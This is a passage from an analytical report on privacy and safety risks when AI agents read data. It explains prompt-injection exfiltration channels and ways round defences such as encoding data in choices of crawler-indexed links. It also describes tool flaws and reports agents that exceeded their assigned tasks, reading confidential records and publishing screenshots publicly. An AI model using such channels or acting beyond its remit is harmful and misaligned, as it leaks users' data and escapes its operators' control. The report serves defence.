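Cutting the number of links, *m*, from a thousand to 26 only about doubles the number of requests an agent needs to send the same data, because capacity grows with the logarithm of *m*. Limiting the number of requests, *n*, does more because capacity grows in direct proportion to it. Even a tight limit still lets some data out. If an agent may fetch five pages and uses the first fetch to load the list of links, four choices among 27 links can then distinguish 27⁴, or 531,441, possibilities. This is too few for an encryption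 key but enough to identify one employee of a large company, or to reveal which of a few thousand diagnoses a patient has.

Anthropic fixed this vulnerability by no longer letting the tool follow links found in pages it had fetched. According to Willison (2026), the company had already identified the problem internally. The fix also prevents an agent from working through documentation spread over many pages. dyb suggests allowing links only on domains the user has named in the conversation, which would preserve much of the tool's usefulness but require an extra confirmation. dyb also suggests watching for long runs of requests to one site in which each address is a character longer than the last. Some ordinary browsing looks similar, so this check would need further conditions to limit false alarms.

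ChatGPT had a similar weakness. After earlier attacks, OpenAI stopped it from adding anything to an address it was given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how an attacker could get around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter, digit and space, and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spells out the data.

### OpenAI's crawler rule

OpenAI's current defence lets ChatGPT open a web address automatically only if the company's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, with no access to conversations or accounts. If it hasn't recorded the address, the system prompts the agent to try another source or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

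This rule makes sense because an address the crawler found without seeing any user's data is very unlikely to contain that data. The rule would have stopped the one-request leaks in EchoLeak and the Superhuman case, because nobody could have published an address containing those emails in advance. It also doesn't depend on recognising an injection.

The agent can still choose among addresses that the crawler has recorded. Rehberger points out on Embrace The Red that anyone with a reasonably large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that a bigger site could supply a vocabulary of thousands. He proposes keeping copies of fetched pages for a few minutes, or barring the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that a repeated letter would no longer produce a second request. This would break the simplest code, but data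 could still leak, because a site with 260 indexed pages could give each of ten positions in a name its own set of 26 addresses, and no address would have to be used twice.

The defence also has to cover every app. OpenAI introduced an earlier address check in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it for a time. OpenAI promises only that the rule will prevent quiet leaks through the address. The page that comes back may still contain false information or further instructions.

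These address rules turn one large leak into many small ones, which are slower and easier to notice, a big improvement for most secrets. Closing the channel completely would require giving up one part of the trifecta or using information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

### Retrieval and the safety of answers

The leaks described so far all need an attacker. Retrieved text can also make a model's answers less safe when nobody has tampered with the text.

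In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models harmful and prejudiced requests, with and without search tools. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time without search, 68% with Wikipedia, and 55% with one of two web-search agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% without search to between 85% and 89% with it. On a test of social stereotypes, Llama 3.2 with web search refused less often than a version of the same model modified to stop it from refusing.

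A single retrieved document produced most of the effect in the Llama model. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds added little, and so did better search. Instructions to consider safety recovered only part of the loss. On 250 harmless prompts, search made no significant difference to the safety score.

In these comparisons, an agent with a search tool receives extra instructions as well as extra text, and being told to search and answer might weaken refusals by itself. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separates the two effects. It pairs 320 harmful requests with real, unaltered web pages and tests eight open models, with GPT-4o scoring the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

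| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Relevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Irrelevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or higher rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant one. Most of that increase appeared when the relevant text was pasted in without a tool. Fetching an irrelevant page produced no increase, which is evidence against the agent's instructions being the cause. Having the model fetch the relevant page in response to the harmful request raised the share slightly more than pasting in the text, perhaps because a model that has begun a task is less likely to refuse it.

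Pages that argued against the harmful act also raised the score, to 2.25. One model had refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after it was given a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. The page contained no threat, so the details must have come from the model. Nawal and colleagues suggest that any text on a dangerous subject can bring out information the model already contains about it. When they masked the subject's keywords in such pages, the refusals returned.

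The effect is much smaller in better-protected models. Pages opposing the harm raised the score by less than a tenth of a point for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though the scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. The tests included none of the strongest models of late 2026. The results support testing a model with its search tool switched on, but they are a weak basis for predicting how much a current model's score would change.

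In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) look at an earlier moment, when the model decides whether to call the tool. They gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. When a model fetched the page, it then gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure the harm that retrieval causes, since a model may be more likely to fetch a page for requests it was already going to fulfil. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of all the requests, mostly from memory.

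In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. A user reading the answer would think that the agent had declined, although it had already contacted the server. The study doesn't count the call itself as harmful because the tool is read-only, which is reasonable for its main experiment, where the request included the address. But when the researchers left the address out, six of the seven models made one up and tried to fetch it for between 16% and 58% of the harmful requests. If an agent with access to a mailbox does the same, the address it makes up can contain private data, which the agent sends to the server even if it writes a refusal.

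## How reading and monitoring damage the system being read

A request can damage the server that receives it even if the address contains nothing private. The server may delete something in response or become too busy to serve anyone else. Monitors can do more damage because many of them run inside the machines they monitor and can take them down when they fail.

### What "safe" means in HTTP

Every request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use, has a method, such as GET or POST. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), calls GET and three other methods "safe" because their defined meaning is essentially read-only. A client using a safe method neither requests nor expects a change on the server, and reasonable use shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden.

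A server can do more than retrieve data when it receives a read request, as Google Forms did in the Superhuman attack. Routine logging can make a server fail if the log fills up, and clicking an ad often charges the advertiser. Fielding and colleagues acknowledge that such extra behaviour may be harmful, but argue that the client didn't ask for it and so isn't accountable for it.

Under the HTTP standard, a website's owner is responsible for what its addresses do, which is sensible because a visitor usually doesn't know. If requesting an address that ends in "page?do=delete" would delete a page, the owner must block that action when the request is a GET. But an owner may not have done so, so someone deciding whether to let an agent use a website can't tell from the request method alone what will happen.

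The set of safe HTTP methods is also growing. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for sending a query in the body of a request, which the server processes before returning the result. Because QUERY counts as safe, software that lets an agent make safe requests without approval may also let it send queries, some of which take far more work to answer than a request for a page.

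### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released a free program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them, but some of those links deleted data when fetched.

The software company 37signals made the web applications Basecamp and Backpack, in which some delete controls were ordinary links. Jason Fried's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) warned other developers that Google's accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page. The applications asked users to confirm a deletion, but the confirmation prompt came from a script that ran when somebody clicked. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the script never ran. eWeek reported that a few users complained that their accounts had disappeared, and 37signals began blocking the program.

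Search engines had followed links for years without deleting the contents of people's accounts, because they couldn't log in. The accelerator ran on the user's own computer, and *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) pointed out that it was loading links inside password-protected applications. An agent that browses in a user's logged-in browser has the same access. It may be told only to look around, but the server can't distinguish its requests from the user's.

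Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Sivonen argued on a web standards mailing list that the accelerator worked properly and the applications were broken, since people expect a link to be harmless and a button to do something. Willison replied to similar arguments that under the standard of the time, GET only "should not" do anything but retrieve, which formally allows exceptions. Sivonen's view has largely won, and the 2022 standard uses "must". But many applications were written before then, and an agent can't predict which of them it will encounter.

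Google planned to contact the affected sites and work on a fix to the program. The accelerator already skipped encrypted HTTPS pages, which protected banks and email services. Nearly every site with a login now uses HTTPS, so the same exemption today would prevent a browsing agent from doing most of its tasks.

Email filters can unsubscribe people from mailing lists by opening the links in incoming messages to check them. To prevent this, a 2017 internet standard by Levine and Herkula has mail programs send a POST request for one-click unsubscribing, which a filter that only fetches links won't send.

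### Read-only database tools

Databases should be easier to protect than websites because the database itself can block changes. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, offers read-only transactions that reject commands that would alter its ordinary tables. Its manual describes this as a high-level notion of read-only that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. This is good enough for most purposes, as long as the agent can't leave the transaction.

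Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a tool that was meant to be read-only but let agents modify the database. Anthropic had published it as a reference example of how to connect a model to PostgreSQL through the Model Context Protocol. The tool ran each agent's query inside a read-only transaction, but it accepted several commands at once, so a query could close the transaction and then change or delete data. A chatbot's user could ask for such a query in plain language and present it as routine maintenance.

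Datadog recommends giving the tool a database account without write permission, but found that this left another problem. The tool kept connections open and shared them between users to save time. One user could change a connection's settings so that the database cancelled any query that took longer than a millisecond, and the next user's queries would then fail. The first user could do this without write permission, and no data changed. By Goguen and Meseguer's test, the first user still interfered with the second. Datadog's patch closes each connection after use, which removes the shared setting but makes every query wait for a new connection.

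A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the tool's release in November 2024. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the published packages stayed unpatched. People were still downloading one of them about 21,000 times a week in August.

Amazon's PostgreSQL tool had related problems in 2026. It checked each query against a list of forbidden inputs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list was incomplete, so a query could modify data that the tool should only have read. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that the tool's default read-only mode could let an outsider with no access to the tool use prompt injection to run commands on the computer hosting the database. This required a database account with unusually high privileges on a customer-managed server. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

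Other tools have failed in similar ways. One database server, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, checked that a query began with SELECT, the command for reading, but more commands could follow it. Forkast describes a PostgreSQL tool whose read-only checks let queries reach files on the server, and blames developers for treating a filter in front of a database as if it were a restriction enforced by the database itself.

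This diagnosis seems right. A filter has to predict from a query's text what the database will do, and the same operation can be written in many ways in SQL. Limiting the account's privileges avoids this problem because the database checks each operation when it happens. AWS recommends using both. Limited accounts take more work to set up and maintain, because somebody has to work out which tables each agent needs and keep the permissions up to date, while connecting with the administrator's account takes a minute.

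### How crawlers use up capacity

A read that changes nothing on the server still takes processor time, memory and bandwidth. Most of the evidence concerns crawlers, many of which collect material for training AI models. Agents looking things up for users put the same kinds of load on a website, though the available surveys don't separate agents from crawlers well.

The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) attributes most of the growth to automated programs collecting images for AI models.

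By the time former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, crawlers had taken up some of the capacity that Wikimedia kept for surges in human traffic. His English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

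Crawlers also cost more to serve than human readers. Wikimedia caches copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but a request for a page that nobody has opened recently has to travel to a core data centre, which costs more. Crawlers make more of these requests because they work through everything, while people tend to read the same pages. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

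These shares imply that a bot's page view was roughly 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive to serve, since (65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4. The figure is approximate because some of the expensive requests aren't page views. Wikimedia identified the bots partly because they didn't run the scripts on its pages as a normal browser would.

Some of the blame may lie with Wikimedia. An editor who commented on the article pointed out that the foundation offers bulk downloads of Wikipedia's text but had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that is available in bulk, because companies prefer a tool that works on every website to one built for Wikimedia. A bulk download would still help the people willing to use it.

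### Repositories, museums and small sites

Smaller organisations have less spare capacity. In April 2025, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed repositories, the online archives where universities keep research papers. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports that over 90% of the 66 repositories that responded had problems with aggressive bots. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory notes that the bots slowed some systems and crashed others, and that some bots got trapped in endless loops, requesting thousands of broken links.

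Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums about bots that collect training data, and found much the same. Of the 43 institutions that responded, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to such bots. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer either survey, so neither shows how common the problem is among all repositories or museums. Together they show that dozens of institutions on several continents had it.

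Complaints about bot traffic have continued in 2026. Hale (2026), in *New report claims bot traffic is growing 6.5 times faster than human*, covers an industry report on the growth of AI traffic, though a growth rate doesn't show how large the traffic is. In June, OpenAIRE's *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories* (2026) announced a working group on what it called an unprecedented increase in automated access. Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, reports that EN World, an independent tabletop games news site, slowed severely in September while 90,000 bots copied its archives.

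Which pages bots request can matter more than how many. A user in the forum thread *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe* complained that a wiki for robotics programmers took 83 seconds to load. An administrator found in the logs that crawlers were requesting the differences between successive versions of every page. The server computes each comparison on request, and human readers rarely request them.

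### A worked example

Suppose a small website can produce 40 uncached pages a second and its human readers request 10. A research agent opens a new page every 10 seconds, so each agent adds 0.1 requests a second. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time needed for each one varies at random, and the server handles them one at a time. The average response time is then

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

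where *μ* is the number of requests the server can handle per second and *λ* is the number that arrive.

| Agents | Requests per second, including readers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 seconds |
| 200 | 30 | 0.1 seconds |
| 280 | 38 | 0.5 seconds |
| 295 | 39.5 | 2 seconds |
| 300 | 40 | Grows without limit |

The first 200 agents add less than a tenth of a second, which nobody would notice. The next 95 add almost two seconds, and five more make the site unusable. Human readers account for only a quarter of the traffic but wait as long as the agents do. No single agent does anything unreasonable, and an evaluation of one agent, or even a hundred, would find no problem.

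On a real server, caching would reduce the load if the agents all wanted the same popular pages, but retries would increase it. HTTP allows clients to repeat a safe request automatically after a connection fails. If every client tries three more times when an overloaded server drops its request, the server may receive up to four times the original traffic.

### Rate limits and read replicas

The usual defence is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. This works well against a single program that sends too many requests. The robotics wiki already had a rate limit, but the crawlers kept changing their internet addresses, so they looked like new visitors. If 90,000 bots each made one request every ten minutes, they would send 150 requests a second in total, and no sensible limit per visitor would stop any of them.

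A website can instead require visitors to identify themselves. Wikimedia announced in March 2026 that it would apply low limits to anonymous requests to its APIs, the interfaces that programs use, and higher limits to identified ones. About a third of API requests were then unidentified, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). The foundation warned that a few legitimate tools might hit the limits. It also had to drop its earlier advice against programs logging in, which had allowed more requests to use cached pages.

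Rate limits can also defeat the purpose of an open collection. Wikimedia's 2025 policy asked crawlers to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, or about 100 terabytes a year. Even if its 144 million files averaged only one megabyte each, a crawler that complied would take about a year and a half to copy them. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Petrillo and Müller, reports that some crawlers, however, get around rate limits and ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website states what crawlers may visit. COAR's guidance on bots, relayed in Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots*, concludes that there is no "silver bullet".

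Inside a company, the database owner knows which agents are reading and can direct them to a read replica, a second copy of the database that continually receives changes from the main one. A badly written query on the replica can't take processor time from customers placing orders or hold a lock on the main database. In PostgreSQL, even an ordinary read locks the table against changes to its structure until the read finishes, and once such a change is waiting, later queries may have to wait behind it.

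A replica needs its own hardware, and its data may lag by a few seconds or more. That lag is usually acceptable for a sales report but could mislead an agent checking whether an item is in stock. A slow read on the replica can also affect the main database. When the main database removes old rows, the replica has to remove them too, but a long query on the replica may still be using them. The administrator can cancel the query, let the replica fall behind, or have the main database keep the old rows longer. Keeping them can make the main database larger and slower.

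### Why monitors fail together

A monitor that watches a machine from the inside often needs more access than the programs it watches. Security software has to see every program that starts and every file that program opens, and to do so before an attacker can switch the software off. On Windows, it has therefore usually run partly in the operating system's kernel. A failure in the kernel usually stops the whole machine, whereas the kernel can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

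Organisations also install the same monitor on nearly every machine, because a machine without it is a gap in their coverage. This weakens one of the main protections against failure, which is keeping a spare. Suppose two servers each fail independently on one day in 1,000, so that both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If both run the same monitor, and a faulty update to it disables both servers on one day in 10,000, the chance of losing both on a given day is about 100 times higher, even though the monitor is ten times as reliable as either server.

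### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security product Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. It can also block attacks, so it isn't purely passive. But the update that caused the outage of 19 July 2024 was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's preliminary review.

The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon's code and the update, which contained rules for examining how programs on a computer communicate. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never looked at it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read it, went past the end of the list into memory it should not have read, and crashed Windows.

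CrowdStrike's checking program passed the update because it also assumed there would be 21 values. The company tested new versions of Falcon's code more heavily than rule updates, and let customers delay installing new versions. It treated rule updates as data and sent them to everyone at once, even though faulty data could crash the code that read it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of the total, but it included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the affected devices crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

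### Amazon's data-collection agent

A monitor can bring down the system it monitors even when it runs outside the kernel. Amazon's *Summary of the October 22, 2012 AWS Service Event in the US-East Region* describes a failure in Elastic Block Store, which provides virtual disks to customers' servers. Each storage server ran a small program, called an agent but unrelated to AI, that reported maintenance data to a central collection server. The data were useful but not urgent, and Amazon had designed the system to tolerate missing reports.

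In the week before the outage, a collection server broke and Amazon replaced it. Some storage servers never received the replacement's address, so their agents kept trying to reach the old one. Each attempt used a little memory that the agent didn't release. The missing reports didn't trigger an alarm because they were considered acceptable. The leak didn't trigger Amazon's memory alarms either, because storage servers normally use most of their memory and the amount varies a lot.

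On Monday morning, the affected servers ran short of memory and could no longer keep up with customers' requests. The system began moving customers' disks to healthy servers, but so many servers were failing at once that it ran out of room for the disks. Reddit and Foursquare were among the sites affected. Amazon didn't finish restoring most of the disks until the afternoon.

Amazon limited how many requests customers could make to the service's control system, to keep it from being overwhelmed. Customers who were trying to move their work elsewhere had their requests rejected, and Amazon later acknowledged that the limit had been too strict.

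Neither failure involved machine learning, but an AI monitor with the same access could cause the same kind of damage. A monitor that runs a model on the machine it watches would probably need far more memory than Amazon's agent did.

### Staged updates and one-way links

After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending rule updates to a few machines first and to the rest in stages, and gave customers control over when they receive them. If it had sent the July update to 1% of machines and waited for crash reports, the same fault might have hit about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release leaves the other 99% of machines without the new rule while they wait, and attackers may already be using the technique it detects.

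Staging works best for faults that appear quickly. Amazon's leak appeared only when an agent couldn't reach its collection server, and then took days to cause trouble. An hour-long trial on machines with a working connection would not have revealed the leak.

Power stations and other industrial plants sometimes send monitoring data out through a one-way link, also called a data diode. One version is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. A monitor outside can't send a command, a query or a faulty update back through it, whatever software it runs. It also can't request lost data, so the plant has to send important readings more than once, and engineers can't adjust the sensors from outside. The link doesn't protect the plant from the data-collection software inside it, which could still leak memory as Amazon's agent did.

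### Freedom from interference

Carmakers face this problem when a data logger and a braking program run on the same chip. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. When software of different safety levels shares hardware, it requires "freedom from interference", which means that a failure in one element can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement.

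This requirement is weaker and more practical than Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. The logger may delay the braking program by a millisecond if the brakes still respond in time. The standard covers interference through memory, timing and the exchange of information. A designer can have the hardware stop the logger from writing to the braking program's memory, give each program a fixed share of processor time, and add checks that detect corrupted or missing messages.

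The same approach would have helped Amazon. After the outage, the company said it would track each program's memory use and limit how much low-priority programs could use. With such a limit, the reporting agent would have run out of its own memory and stopped, and Amazon would have lost some maintenance data.

Reserving resources is wasteful, because the logger's share of processor time may sit idle while another program needs it. Demonstrating the separation also takes a lot of analysis and testing. A carmaker that can't demonstrate it has to develop the logger to the same standard as the brakes, which usually costs much more. Few companies outside safety-critical industries would do either for a program that only collects data.

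Freedom from interference is also limited to failures that spread from one element to another. ISO 26262 treats failures with a shared cause separately, and calls the absence of both kinds "independence". A hospital with a main server and a perfectly isolated backup would still have lost both in July 2024 if both ran Falcon on Windows. It could have avoided this by using a different company's monitor on the backup, but it would have had to pay for licences and staff for two products.

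## What is recorded and inferred, and how being watched changes people

On 15 October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. AI companies had been testing the agents and voluntarily told CERT-In that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks. The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in places like public code repositories, according to The New Indian Express's *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

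None of the Indian organisations noticed that AI agents had broken into their systems. The AI company reported the incident in every case, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), and CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) adds that the agents came from more than one developer and were running on the open internet. The disclosure covers only incidents that a developer found and chose to report, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

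An organisation could easily miss unauthorised reading. The system lets anyone with a valid password read files, and reading leaves them in place and unchanged, so nothing stops working and no customer complains. The access log may have an entry for each read, but somebody has to look at it and know who should have been reading what.

### Why nobody can undo a read

A company can restore a lost file from a backup, but it can't make a file secret again after someone has read it. It can ask the reader to delete their copy, but even if they honestly do so, another copy may survive in a log that neither side remembers.

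A company can limit the harm from a leaked password by changing it quickly, since the old one then stops working. No similar fix exists for a leaked diagnosis, home address or the terms of a planned merger. If the owner never detects that the password was read, as in India, it stays in use.

### Where a secret goes after an agent reads it

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program can't connect to its database. The agent opens a configuration file that contains the database password. The software around the model adds the file to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as most do, the password has now left the developer's computer, and the software may send it again at each later step. The software also saves a transcript so the developer can resume the session. The provider may keep a log to investigate abuse, and if a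 request fails, an error report may include the whole request.

Each copy is another place the password can leak from. If there are six copies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Over five years it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Real leaks aren't independent and nobody knows the true rates, but the calculation shows why the length of time a company keeps old transcripts matters.

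Agents also tend to read more than they need. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the PC instead, and leaked live passwords.

Even a safety feature can copy secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs certain commands, and the user can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password in it, and some developers publish that file with the rest of their project. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories and another 1,160 in places like shared settings, saved chat transcripts and the history of earlier versions.

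Developers try to remove secrets before sharing records, but they have to know where the secrets are. Blog author Foma (2026) describes how the export feature in an agent called Hermes left out password files, logs and session transcripts but included reports of failed requests, which contained the user's access credentials in plain text. Foma found seven such reports on one computer, in an undocumented folder.

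The most serious documented case involves Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had given to a supplier, Fireworks AI. The key gave read-only access to a store of agent transcripts, mostly from 2025, from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on them. Some transcripts still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into other Cursor systems. The attacker eventually placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where as many as 5,000 users may have received it in about eleven hours.

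Cursor exposed transcripts from fewer than 0.05% of its users, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials compromised, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). Even at this small scale, the exposure was enough to turn read access into the ability to distribute software.

Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly without realising it. The developers had asked coding agents to prove that a visual change worked. The agents took screenshots, couldn't attach them to a private project from the command line, and put them in a public one instead. One set showed a utility company's billing records. Images are harder to check than text because security scanners generally look for passwords in text and don't read images. In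 93% of cases, the images were also in an employee's personal account, where an employer wouldn't normally look.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that more than a dozen agents at one software vendor adopted the practice of publishing screenshots within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings. Read-only access would have stopped the agents from publishing the screenshots, but not from taking them.

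Records can also reach people with a legal right to them. In January 2026, US district judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it over copyright. The users who had typed those conversations weren't parties to the case.

Foma reports that Cursor responded to its breach partly by scanning its stores for secrets, and argues that this comes too late because the secrets are already in the record. It is safer to remove them before anything is saved, or to keep them from the model altogether. For example, a separate program can hold the database password and add it to each request the agent has written, so that the password never enters the context. This works well for passwords, but not for medical notes that the agent has to read to summarise them.

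Keeping fewer records would reduce the risk further, but it would also make it harder to find out what an agent did. The developers in the Indian cases discovered their agents' actions through internal reviews, which presumably relied on logs. If they had deleted all their records at the end of each test, probably nobody would know about the intrusions. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed logs for a short time where few people can access them, and then keep only a list of the systems the agent contacted.

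### What robots record

A robot's sensors record whatever is in front of them, including people who never agreed to use the robot. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* (2022), Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 images that test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaner had taken inside people's homes in 2020. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, which pays people to label data, because a vacuum needs labelled pictures to learn to recognise furniture. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of them in private groups on social media.

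iRobot said that these were modified development models, that the households had agreed to the recording, and that customers' vacuums worked differently. This is a fair defence of the product, but several testers later told Guo that they hadn't understood that people would look at the pictures. The robot had no fault and nobody hacked it. The leak came three steps later, from a worker at another company.

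A robot may send data without its owner's knowledge. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the network traffic of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They found that the robot sent sensor readings and software status reports to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. Earlier that year, Makris and Finisterre had found an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let anyone with its key look through the dog's cameras. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the security problems users had reported.

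Many manufacturers collect status reports to find faults, and even routine readings can reveal a lot. A battery level every five minutes is much less intrusive than a live video feed, but the times when a household robot moves and charges would still show when the family is usually out.

### Inference from harmless details

An AI system can infer a sensitive fact that appears in no record. Suppose an assistant has permission to read a company's calendars, expenses and canteen orders. An employee blocks out every third Tuesday afternoon, claims for a taxi to a street with a hospital on it, and orders almost no lunch for several days afterwards. The assistant could reasonably guess that the employee is having chemotherapy. Because permissions apply to files and no file contains the diagnosis, an administrator could not have restricted access to it directly.

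Harmless details can also identify people when combined, since each one rules out part of the population. Picking one person out of 340 million Americans takes log₂ 340,000,000, or about 28 bits of information. A date of birth supplies up to about 15 bits, a five-digit postcode about 15, and sex 1. The total of 31 would be more than enough if people were spread evenly over postcodes and ages, but they aren't, so some people share all three details. Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination was unique for 87% of Americans, and Golle estimated 63% in 2006.

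Linking such details used to require structured data or hours of searching, but language models can do it from ordinary prose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) removed directly identifying details from the comments of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave the comments to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named 67% of the users. When it gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time, and each attempt cost a few dollars.

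They also tested whether models could match accounts between two large collections. A model first extracted identifying details from each account, such as a profession or a favourite film. A search then found accounts with similar details, and a model compared the best candidates and decided whether any belonged to the same person. When tuned so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

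These numbers probably overstate the danger to careful people. The researchers could check the agent's answers only for users whose identity they already knew, so they chose people who had linked their forum account to their real name. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner would reveal less. But the models available in late 2026 are stronger than those in the experiment. An error rate of 10% also means that the agent names some people wrongly, and they might be accused of something a stranger wrote.

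In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked models to guess eight personal attributes, including income, location and relationship status, from comments on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. Using models cost about a hundredth as much as having people do the same work. One example is a comment about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. Software that removes names and places would leave this comment unchanged.

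The researchers compared GPT-4's guesses with those of human labellers who had studied the same Reddit profiles, and counted only attributes that the labellers were fairly sure of. They didn't check the answers with the users themselves. The 85% therefore shows that the model can match a person who has time to investigate, but gives less idea of how often it would be right about a randomly chosen user. Matching an investigator at a hundredth of the cost is still worrying for privacy, because until recently almost everybody was protected by not being worth hours of a stranger's time.

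Removing sensitive fields therefore protects people less than it seems to. An organisation can also limit how many sources one agent may combine, or forbid it to answer questions about named individuals. Either rule would also block useful work, such as planning a team's holidays.

### Reading less after the surveillance revelations

People who believe somebody is recording them may change what they do, even if no record leaks. Lawyers call this a chilling effect when it discourages lawful behavior. The effect is hard to measure because people can't easily report what they would otherwise have read.

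In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20% after June 2013. They had been rising before the revelations and tended to decline afterwards, which suggests that the change lasted.

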